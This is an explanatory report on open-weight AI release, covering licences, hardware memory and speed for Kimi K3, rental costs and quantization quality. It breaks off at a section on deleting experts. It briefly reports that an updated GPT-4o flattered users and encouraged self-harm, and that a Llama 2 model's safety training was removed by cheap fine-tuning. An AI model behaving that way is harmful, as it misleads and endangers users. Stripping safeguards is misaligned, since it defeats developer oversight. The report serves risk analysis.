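# Who can use released AI model weights: hardware, hosting and licences as drivers of open-weight risk

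## What does releasing a model's weights make possible, and for whom?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's help and can alter it. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Kimi K3, a recent and very large example, has 2.8 trillion weights and was published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in July 2026.

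Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models. Several other arrangements fall between closed models and published weights. "Open-weight" also means less than "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. Publishing weights still has benefits. Researchers can study the internals of a near-frontier model, hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and small teams can adapt a model to a language its developer neglected.

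### Running a model

Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and produces an answer one token at a time. Each token takes billions of multiplications. Ordinary processors do this slowly, so people who run large models use accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built for this arithmetic and equipped with fast memory. The weights have to be in memory while the model runs. If they do not fit on one accelerator, the operator has to spread them over several.

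Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design to reduce arithmetic. The developer divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts per token. Its active parameters, the weights used for each token, number 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, or about one in 27. The operator still has to store all the weights, because the router may pick different experts for the next token. The memory needed therefore depends on the model's total size, while the arithmetic per token depends on its active parameters. Such a model can be cheap per token for a company with a rack of accelerators but too large for a person with one accelerator to run.

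### What the developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls. This lets the developer monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model altogether (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this for downloaded copies. Supporters of open release do not dispute this. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against prohibiting open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

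*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's record to illustrate that a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think this would deter many casual misusers, but a determined one would find the files elsewhere. Some developers release models through channels that nobody can close. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol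 designed so that no single party can control it, according to a 2024 report on widely available weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

Safeguards are little more effective. A filter that screens requests and answers is separate software, so whoever runs the model can switch it off. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights take more effort to remove, usually through fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. K3 is forty times that size, so the cost would be different, though the same method might work.

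The underlying fear is proliferation, the spread of a harmful capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, to people who could not otherwise have had it. Bengio and colleagues define a related measure, marginal risk, as the extent to which a release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The NTIA's definition is stricter. It counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from search engines, small models and other technology, and the risk from open weights already in circulation. One weakness of the measure is that small increases from a series of releases can add up to a large one.

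Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to a UK AI Security Institute estimate cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If that estimate is right, an open release seldom creates a cyber capability that didn't already exist. It makes the capability available without the developer's controls, and the size of the added risk then depends on how many people can use the weights.

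### Five steps from publication to use

Far fewer people can run a large model than can download it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates availability from accessibility, and sorts the obstacles to access into resourcing (chips and money), technical usability (software, skill and legal terms) and utility (whether the model suits the need, for instance in the user's language). Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, said in a talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, that people often lack the resources to deploy or host the larger open-weight models. Below, practical accessibility means whether a given person or group can run a model at a useful speed, quality and cost.

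A would-be user meets the obstacles in a rough order, which gives five steps.

The first requirement for using released weights is permission, which comes from a licence. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use, while others set conditions. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3, which RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, describes in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) as more restrictive than the one for the earlier K2. Unlike the other requirements, a licence can be ignored by someone who wants to use the model anyway.

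Obtaining the files mostly takes time. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that K3's weights total 1.56 terabytes. They would take about 35 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection and would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk.

Most people stop at loading the model, because the weights have to fit into working memory, which is far scarcer than disk space. Users can rent accelerators from cloud companies by the hour instead of owning them, but somebody has to pay for enough of them to hold the weights at once.

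A model that runs may still be too slow or too expensive to be useful, depending on the task. At one token a second, a short answer of 100 tokens takes under two minutes, which a patient user might accept. A long programming task that consumes 100,000 tokens would take more than a day.

Users can adapt a model to a task just by writing good instructions and connecting it to other software. They can also fine-tune it, which needs more hardware than inference does. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model, needs 810 gigabytes of memory to load at its original precision and 3.25 terabytes, about four times as much, to fine-tune in full. Methods that train only a small add-on need less hardware, but the resulting model performs somewhat worse.

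Four factors affect these steps: hardware, the licence, the community's work to shrink models, and third-party hosts. The community shrinks a model through quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) or pruning (deleting parts such as rarely used experts). A third-party host is a company other than the developer that runs an open-weight model on its own accelerators and sells access to it.

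| Step | Hardware | Shrinking | Third-party hosting | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being permitted | No effect | No effect | Adds the host's own terms | Sets the conditions |
| Obtaining the files | Little effect | Smaller download | User can skip the step | Little effect once copies circulate |
| Loading the model | Sets the limit | Lowers the requirement | Host does it | Indirect, if it limits who may host |
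| Running it fast and cheaply enough | Sets speed and cost | Often helps | Host does it for a fee | Indirect, if it limits who may host |
| Adapting it | Sets the limit on fine-tuning | Can help | Only as far as the host allows | May forbid some purposes |

How far people can get through the rows of the table depends on their skills and resources. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the consultancy Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of actor. Ordinary users rely on tools that others have built. Skilled developers have a single machine with accelerators and can do light fine-tuning. Professional teams can fine-tune a model fully and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have money and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Because the largest models take so much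 computing and expertise to serve and fine-tune, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to be concentrated in the best-equipped group. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before testing a model, with money and infrastructure among the six attributes to specify.

Tse and colleagues also raise an objection to their own expectation. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. This objection is serious for small models but weaker for a model like K3, because the altered copy takes up as much memory as the original. Ordinary users would not have to adapt the model themselves, but they would have the same difficulty loading it until somebody shrinks the altered copy or offers it as a hosted service.

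### Two explanations

People who assess open releases tend to rely on one of two explanations of who ends up using a model, often without saying so. The licence explanation is that legal terms decide who uses it. The hardware explanation is that the terms matter little, and use depends on who has the accelerators to run the model or can reach a host that does.

If the licence explanation is right, permissively licensed models should have clearly more users than other models of similar size and quality. A developer that tightens its terms should lose users, especially companies covered by a threshold clause, which applies only above a stated revenue or number of users. Uses that the acceptable use policy forbids, such as weapons development, should be rare. Among models with matching licences, size should make little difference to how many users a model has.

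If hardware is what mainly limits the use of released models, use would fall as memory requirements rise, whatever the licence. It would jump when someone published a quantized version that fits common machines, or when hosts began to sell access, even if the licence terms stayed the same. Few people would run their own copies of the largest models, and many more would use them through a handful of hosts. Uses the licence forbids would occur wherever a model is easy to run.

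One well-known case counts against the simple view that licences determine who can use released weights. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models although the licence prohibited military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that the technical accessibility of weights is a more pressing concern than legal restrictions, where accessibility means that anyone can download the files. The case is evidence that a licence failed to stop a determined user, but it does not show that a shortage of accelerators would have done so.

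The answer may well differ between users, since a large company has lawyers who read licences and a criminal group does not. A licence could still affect the criminal group indirectly. If its terms keep reputable companies from hosting a model, anyone without their own accelerators, including the group, loses the easiest way to use it.

Neither explanation establishes how long a barrier lasts. *Small models, big threats* (2026), an analysis of benchmark scores for more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, reports that the model size needed for competitive scores fell more than tenfold in a year. Most people may still lack the hardware to run a particular model long after a smaller one has matched it.

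It is hard to tell whether a model's size or its licence has more effect on who uses it, because the two tend to change together. K3 is nearly three times as large as its one-trillion-parameter predecessor (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026) and has a stricter licence, so if fewer people run it, either could be the reason. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max shows the same pattern within one release. RedMonk reports that the 27-billion-parameter version has a standard Apache licence and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version a commercially restrictive one. It would be more informative to compare cases where only one factor changes, such as two models of equal size under different licences, or a single model before and after hosts start offering it. Even then, the usual measure of use is the download count, which leaves out people who pay a host to run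 the model and includes people who download it but cannot load it.

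## How much hardware does a frontier open-weight model need?

Two calculations give a first idea of the hardware any model needs. One estimates how much memory the model takes up, and the other gives the maximum speed at which a given machine could run it. Anyone can do both using figures that developers publish with the weights.

### Memory

memory = (number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8) + working memory

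The memory needed to store a model's weights is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. Developers usually train at 16 bits per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights needs 54 gigabytes (GB) for the weights alone. At 4 bits, they should take 13.5 GB. The model also needs working memory for its record of the conversation so far and scratch space for the arithmetic.

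In practice, a compressed model needs more memory than its number of weights multiplied by the bits per weight. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B at 54 GB in 16 bits, 30 GB in 8 bits and 20.5 GB in 4 bits. The calculation is right at 16 bits but a third too low at 4 bits, probably because people who compress a model keep its most sensitive parts at higher precision. The calculation is closer for mixture-of-experts models. In the 375-billion-weight model that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes, the experts hold 97% of the weights, so compressing only the experts saves nearly as much memory as compressing the whole model. Even so, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a large Korean model, gives a minimum of 646 GB at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits, so halving the bits cuts the memory by 43% rather than half.

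At 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes (TB) (2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8), but the published files total 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from components that Moonshot AI's configuration file exempts from 4-bit storage, including the attention layers, the output layer and the image-reading component. The rest comes from the 4-bit format itself, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor for every group of 32 weights, or nearly 90 GB in total.

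Most 4-bit models are compressed copies of a 16-bit original, but Moonshot rounded K3's weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work at that precision. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, a guide from the cloud company DigitalOcean, points out that running K3 at 16 bits would not improve its quality. Fine-tuning, however, needs higher precision, and at 16 bits the weights alone would take up 5.6 TB.

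K3 needs little working memory for a model of its size. In a conventional model, every layer stores some numbers for each token of the conversation, which the model uses when processing later tokens. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers do this. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which condenses the conversation into a summary of fixed size. Dugan estimates that one conversation takes about 1 GB at 8,000 tokens and 15 GB at K3's limit of a million, plus 60 GB for scratch space and software. Including the weights, one user therefore needs a little over 1.6 TB.

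### Speed

To produce a token, the processor has to read every active weight out of memory. That sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver each second, limits how fast K3 can generate text. K3 has to read its 104 billion active parameters, which take up 52 GB at 4 bits, for each token. It therefore can't generate more than about 15 tokens a second on memory that moves 800 GB a second, which is typical of high-end desktop workstations. Featherless, a company that sells hosted access to K3, calculates a limit of 11 tokens a second for ordinary server memory at 576 GB a second, and says real speeds are well below that. K3 always writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a response with 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer would take about 15 minutes at 11 tokens a second.

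Memory bandwidth limits speed much less on a rack of accelerators. NVIDIA's B300 delivers about 8 TB a second, so eight of them could in theory produce over 1,200 tokens a second. In tests with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, K3 produced 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight B300s and 118 on sixteen, a gain of 6% (vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026)). Past a certain point, communication between the chips, rather than memory, limits speed, which is why Moonshot also halved the width of the data that K3 sends to its experts. Speculative decoding, in which a small helper model drafts several tokens ahead and K3 checks them in one pass, raised the speeds to 331 and 370 tokens a second.

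The table applies both sums to four models of very different sizes. The weight counts for gpt-oss-120b come from OpenAI. The machine listed for Kimi K2.6 is the one in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* recipe, and the model's actual size comes from ModemGuides' *Kimi K2.7-Code Is Open-Source. Running It Yourself Is Another Story* (2026).

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Memory by the sum, 4 bits | Actual size, 4 bits | Read per token | Ceiling at 800 GB/s | Typical machine |
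|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 20.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 59 tokens/s | One 24 GB gaming card |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 58.5 GB | about 65 GB | 2.6 GB | about 310 tokens/s | One 80 GB accelerator |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | about 610 GB | 16 GB | 50 tokens/s | Eight H200 accelerators |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | 1,560 GB | 52 GB | 15 tokens/s | Eight B300 accelerators |

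gpt-oss-120b has four times as many weights as the Qwen model and could run about five times as fast, on any machine that can hold it. Kimi K2.6 would be perfectly usable at workstation speeds. What keeps it off desks is the 610 GB.

### What K3 needs in practice

The vLLM developers put the minimum for K3 at one server with eight B300s, or sixteen of the smaller B200s. Their deployment recipe also lists AMD's MI355X as an alternative and recommends several servers for production traffic. Eight B300s at 288 GB each hold 2,304 GB, which leaves about 743 GB free after loading K3, according to the cloud company Spheron. Eight B200s hold 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis therefore had to spread the model over two B200 servers when benchmarking it (*Kimi K3: The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*, 2026).

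Six B300s would have enough memory to run K3 for one user. Dugan explains that nobody sets it up that way because the software splits each layer evenly across two, four or eight chips, and cloud companies rent B300s one at a time or in groups of eight.

Moonshot AI's launch post recommends 64 or more accelerators, eight times the vLLM minimum, because the model runs more efficiently when more chips share a very fast connection. This advice suits a company serving the public. NVIDIA's recipes fall between the two figures. They use 16 of its current chips per copy of the model, and 24 or 32 when one group of chips processes the prompts and another generates the answers.

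The vLLM minimum isn't a hard floor either, since people have run K3 on older chips. Hyperstack, another cloud company, had it running on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out (Hyperstack's guide). A deployment report on K3's Hugging Face page describes a working setup on 16 H200s. vLLM loaded too much onto each chip, so the author switched to a rival program and fixed two configuration faults. The resulting setup generated 16.8 tokens a second for one user, about a seventh of the speed on 16 newer chips. H100s and H200s can store 4-bit weights but have to convert them before calculating. Someone who can accept slow output can run K3 on a good deal more hardware than the official documentation suggests.

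### What it costs

Rental prices vary a lot by provider. In October, Thunder Compute (2026), a GPU cloud company, found list prices for the B300 between $7.10 an hour at Modal and $17.80 at Amazon. A market index put the B300 at $10.85 and the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November 2026 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*). The table uses the index for these two chips, Featherless's September median of $4.29 for the H200, and July prices from Hyperstack and Dugan for the other machines.

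| Machine | Total memory | Holds K3? | Rent per hour | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300 | 2,304 GB | Yes | $87 | $63,000 |
| 8 B200 | 1,536 GB | No | $76 | n/a |
| 16 B200 | 3,072 GB | Yes | $152 | $111,000 |
| 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | Yes, slowly | $69 | $50,000 |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | Yes | $64 | $47,000 |
| 8 AMD MI350X | 2,304 GB | Yes | $38 | $28,000 |

The AMD price is for a reserved machine, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

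Featherless puts the price of a server with eight H200s at $320,000 to $420,000. K3 needs two, which would cost roughly $740,000 to buy before power, cooling and staff, or about as much as renting the same chips for 15 months. Featherless wants readers to pay for hosting instead, but the calculation is easy to check.

Judging by the monthly figures, probably only companies can afford to run K3 continuously. But the purchase price of the hardware is a poor guide to who is shut out, because hardware can be rented by the hour. Eight B300s cost about $2,100 a day at the index price, so a small group with a definite job and the skill to set up the software could afford to run K3 for a day or a week.

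So far, a K3-sized machine has not become cheaper to rent. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracked 75 providers and found that the median hourly price of the newest chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Some of that rise reflects the addition of expensive chips such as the B300 to the listings. Over the same period, the median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for the middle group, which includes the H100 and H200, rose slightly.

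### Why one user pays so much more than a host

One person who rented eight B300s at the index price and ran K3 nonstop at 111 tokens a second would generate about 400,000 tokens an hour, at about $217 per million. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens through its own service. Renting would cost real users even more per token, because they pause constantly. For a heavy user who gets through 50 million tokens a month, Dugan finds that the service costs at most $750, against $27,800 for the cheapest suitable machine.

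The machine costs the same whether one person uses it or fifty, and a single user leaves the chips mostly idle. When many requests arrive together, the software processes them as a batch, generating one token for each request per pass, so the chips do more work for the same rent. In the H200 report, one request got 16.8 tokens a second, while 54 simultaneous requests got 146.9 in total. At $69 an hour, that cuts the cost of output from about $1,130 per million tokens to $130.

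That is still nearly nine times Moonshot's price. Lambda, a cloud company, measured 298 tokens a second on 16 B200s with 32 simultaneous requests, each with about 8,000 tokens of input. At Moonshot's rates for input and output, that work would bring in about $29 an hour, while the chips rent for $152 an hour. Serving K3 to a few dozen users on a couple of servers is evidently unprofitable at those rates.

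K3's design partly explains this. Each token uses only one expert in 56. If requests fell on experts at random, a batch of 54 tokens would use about 62% of the experts in each layer, and most of those would be read from memory for a single token. With 1,000 tokens in the batch, each expert would serve about 18 tokens per reading. Large savings from sharing therefore require many simultaneous users and enough chips to hold all their conversations, which fits Moonshot's advice to use 64 accelerators or more. On NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, the vLLM team reports over 2,000 tokens a second per chip at the high-throughput end. At the index price, that is about $1.50 per million tokens, though the count probably includes input tokens, which cost much less to process than output tokens.

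Sources disagree on how many conversations a machine can hold at once. Dugan estimates that eight accelerators have about 600 GB left over after loading K3, enough for some 40 conversations of a million tokens each. SemiAnalysis found that eight B300s could hold 3.25 million tokens in total, or about three such conversations. SemiAnalysis's measurement is the better guide, because Dugan seems to treat the spare memory as one pool, whereas software that splits each layer across the chips keeps a copy of much of the conversation record on every chip. The H200 report supports this explanation, since each chip used about 26 kilobytes for every token in the record. When SemiAnalysis replayed recorded coding sessions, with a median of 142,000 input tokens per turn, total output rose until about eight sessions ran at once. After that the server ran short of memory, discarded earlier work and had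 to redo it.

An eight-B300 server thus suits a small team, or what the cloud company Runpod calls "low-concurrency internal serving". Someone who runs K3 on one will usually be paying for control, privacy or freedom from a host's rules.

Batching slows responses for each user. Each of Lambda's 32 users got 9.3 tokens a second and waited an average of over nine seconds for the first. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens a second at Moonshot's prices, less than a third of what a lone user gets from eight chips.

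### Models are outgrowing home machines

The largest open-weight models have grown about fourfold in a year and a half. Moonshot says its models held the size record for nine of the twelve months before K3. DeepSeek's V4 Pro held it in between. The V4 Pro figures below come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

| Released | Model | Total weights | Active weights | Memory by the sum, 4 bits | Each ■ is about 100 GB |
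|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (same size as V3) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 336 GB | ■■■ |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 500 GB | ■■■■■ |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | ■■■■■■■■ |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| *For comparison* | *Best home workstation, 2026* | | | *512 GB* | ■■■■■ |

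The workstation comes from ModemGuides' June 2026 list of home hardware. It could hold R1 at 4 bits, but the Kimi K2 models only with heavier compression. K3 would need four of these machines linked together. The largest gaming cards have 32 GB, less than half a square on this scale.

Owners willing to accept slow output could once avoid buying accelerators by filling a server with cheap ordinary memory. Rising memory prices have largely ruled this out. According to market trackers cited by ModemGuides, DDR5, the current standard, costs about four times what it did in July 2025, as data centres buy up supply. In a discussion on K3's Hugging Face page, one enthusiast proposed running the model on second-hand server parts for $6,200 to $9,200. Others replied that the memory alone would cost far more, and their prices imply about $50,000 for 1.5 TB of new modules or over $20,000 for used ones.

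The plan also assumed 50 billion active parameters, but K3 has 104 billion. The proposed server's memory can read 300 to 340 GB a second, which limits K3 to about six tokens a second. The same server could run R1 almost three times as fast, because K3 reads 52 GB per token and R1 reads under 19. Active weights hardly grew between R1 and V4 Pro, so owners of slow memory lost little speed as models got bigger. K3 is the first of these models to need both much more memory and much more memory bandwidth.

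## How far do quantization and pruning lower that requirement?

People who lack the hardware to run a model can shrink it. The smallest published versions of Kimi K3 that keep every expert need about 610 GB of memory rather than 1.6 TB, and they are measurably worse than the original. Versions with deleted experts go down to 181 GB, but they lose whole languages or basic facts.

### How quantization works

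Quantization replaces precise weights with small whole numbers. The program that does this:

1. divides the weights into small groups (K3's format puts 32 in each);
2. chooses a scale for each group, usually so that the largest weight matches the largest whole number available;
3. divides every weight by the scale and rounds the result;
4. stores the whole numbers, along with one scale per group.

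When someone runs the model, the software multiplies each whole number by its scale to rebuild an approximate weight.

Four bits represent 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7, while two bits represent only four, from −2 to 1. If the largest weight in a group of four is 0.70, the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10 at 4 bits and 0.70 ÷ 1 = 0.70 at 2 bits.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
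| Original | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Stored at 4 bits | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Stored at 2 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from 2 bits | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average error is about 0.02 at 4 bits and 0.12 at 2 bits, where three of the four weights become zero. A better scale, −0.35, gives the 2-bit numbers −2, 1, 0 and 0, which convert back to 0.70, −0.35, 0 and 0, and the average error falls below 0.05 with no increase in size. Two files of the same size can therefore differ a lot in quality. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open-weight models, reports in its guide to Kimi K2.6 that changing one divisor used to choose the scale cut the rounding error of a 4-bit copy from 1.8% to almost nothing.

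### Spending the bits where they matter

Most compressed copies of large models use mixed precision, in which some layers keep more bits per weight than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, the extra bits add little to the file size because the experts hold nearly all the weights. Unsloth's "2-bit" copy of DeepSeek R1 stores most expert weights at 2 bits but keeps the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, at 4 to 6 bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives its average as 2.7 bits per weight. The bit counts in such file names are approximate, and Unsloth's "1-bit" K3 averages about 1.7 bits.

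*GEMQ* (2026) compares uniform and mixed precision on a DeepSeek model with 15.7 billion weights. The original model's average score over seven tests is 64.2, which falls to 50.1 when all the weights are stored at 2 bits. Giving some experts more bits than others, while keeping an average of 2 bits, raises the score to 53.8, recovering about a quarter of the loss.

### Measuring the damage

Makers of compressed files usually publish two measures, because both are quick to compute.

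Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is that probability. A perfect predictor would score 1. K3's 1.46 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 1 ÷ 1.46, or 69%. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which the compressed model and the original pick the same most likely next token, given the same preceding text.

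Unsloth published these results for K3:

| Version | File size | Top-1 agreement | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless copy | 1,560 GB | 100% by definition | 1.46 | 69% |
| 2-bit, largest | 861 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 | 58% |
| 2-bit, smallest | 711 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 | 47% |
| 1-bit, medium | 649 GB | 81.2% | 2.36 | 42% |
| 1-bit, small | 594 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 | 39% |

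The 79% agreement is measured one token at a time, so it does not mean that the small version can do 79% of what K3 can do. If disagreements occurred at random, the two models would write the same ten tokens in a row only 9% of the time. But many disagreements are harmless, such as a synonym or a different start to a sentence, while others, such as a wrong digit or file name, ruin the result. The measure counts them all equally. The test also resets the text to the correct version after every token, so it can't show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes.

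Perplexity can also understate how much ability a model loses. In the *GEMQ* results, the mixed 2-bit version's perplexity on one text was only 15% higher than the original's, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 54.9 to 28.6, where guessing would score 25. Its score on a test of everyday common sense fell less, from 78 to 68.

The K3 figures also come from the company that made the files and chose the test text. A second maker, AtomicChat, got nearly the same result with its own compression. Its *Kimi-K3-GGUF* lists a 590 GB version with 78.7% agreement and a perplexity of 2.52, against 1.45 for its reference copy. This is some reassurance, although AtomicChat warns that such figures can't be compared across publishers, who use different texts and reference models. Compressed files can also be faulty. Unsloth found a perplexity of 54.56 in another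 community version of K3, which was slightly larger than Unsloth's smallest version, and AtomicChat treats values in the tens as a sign that a file is broken.

Apart from these numbers, the evidence on the full-expert versions comes mostly from demonstrations. In a discussion on Unsloth's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* page, a user gave Moonshot's service and the 861 GB version the same prompt for an animation of a bursting aquarium. Another commenter called the compressed model's attempt "not bad" but noticed that the glass had disappeared. A third, unsatisfied with the usual measures, asked Unsloth to work with a benchmarking firm.

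### What independent tests found

Zhao and colleagues at China Unicom, a Chinese telecoms company, ran DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight models through nine tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. Their baseline was 8-bit, the precision DeepSeek released the models in.

| Model | Compressed version | Size | Drop in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4-bit | 377 GB | 0.7% |
| R1 | Ordinary 3-bit | 298 GB | 1.8% |
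| R1 | Unsloth's mixed 2-bit | 212 GB | 0.9% |
| V3 | Ordinary 2-bit | 228 GB | 8.9% |
| V3, March 2025 update | Ordinary 2-bit | 228 GB | 14.7% |

The mixed 2-bit file did better than an ordinary 3-bit file that was 40% larger. Unsloth did not make this measurement, but it supports Unsloth's method. The contrast with the ordinary 2-bit files is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues tested the two kinds on different models. R1 reasons at length before answering, which may have given it more chances to correct itself. Losses also varied by task. At 2 bits, V3 fell from 38% to 15% on a high-school mathematics competition but lost only four points on MMLU. Differences of about one percentage point mean little, since some scores moved by six points between repeated runs.

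These tests require one answer at a time. Errors have more room to build up in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *QuantClaw* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six models of 9 to 744 billion weights on 104 agent tasks, first at their usual precision and then at 4 bits. The smallest lost about 4% of its score. The three above 200 billion weights lost less than 2% or gained slightly. Scores fell most on coding, command-line and safety-critical tasks, and held up well on research and reading comprehension.

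Quantization can make an agent more error-prone while barely changing its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service requests, with 456 conversations per setting. One 31-billion-weight model finished about as many telecoms tasks at 4 bits as at 16 (65.4% against 66.7%), but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The score barely changed because the benchmark ends a conversation only after ten failed calls. When Jang and colleagues counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. Quantization made existing errors more frequent and created almost no new kinds. Models that rarely invented tools at 16 bits mostly still rarely did so after quantization, and only two of the ten combinations of model and task area showed significant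 damage.

Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, saw something similar in small coding agents. They found no significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits, but one 7-billion-weight model's first-try successes fell from 17 to 0, while its successes after running and revising the code rose from 10 to 25. An agent like that still solves problems, but it needs more tokens, which matters to someone whose machine is already slow.

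There is less evidence on how agents perform below 4 bits, and the results are worse. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of three models doing tool-based tasks in Polish, recommends never running them below 3 bits for agent work. Unsloth's 594 GB and 861 GB versions of K3 both average less than 3 bits. The recommendation may not apply to K3, because the study tested much smaller models and Zhang and colleagues found that large ones tolerate compression better. It is still a reason to doubt that a 1-bit K3 keeps most of the original's ability at long tasks.

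### Why K3 has less to squeeze out

Most developers release weights at 8 or 16 bits, and the first reduction, to 4 bits, barely lowers performance. Mehboob and colleagues shrank 16-bit models by a factor of about 3.4 with little loss. K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, was quantized to 4 bits during training, so its size of 1.56 TB already reflects this reduction.

Quantization shrinks K3 proportionally less than R1 because Moonshot already released K3 in 4-bit form. Unsloth's 2-bit R1 is 68% smaller than DeepSeek's release, while its largest 2-bit K3, at a similar 2.5 bits per weight, is only 45% smaller than Moonshot's. Kimi K2.6, also released in 4-bit form, similarly shrinks from 610 GB to about 350 GB in its 2-bit version.

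The weights of a model trained at 4 bits are fitted to one particular set of rounding steps, so a copy with different steps loses a little accuracy even at the same number of bits. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4*, a conversion of K2.6 to the 4-bit format that K3 uses, scores 0.57 points lower on MMLU than Moonshot's own 4-bit release. Part of that loss may come from also rounding the model's intermediate results to 4 bits.

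Training at 4 bits gives people who have the hardware for the full file the best quality the model has, but it hurts those who hoped to compress the model to fit their own machine.

### Deleting experts

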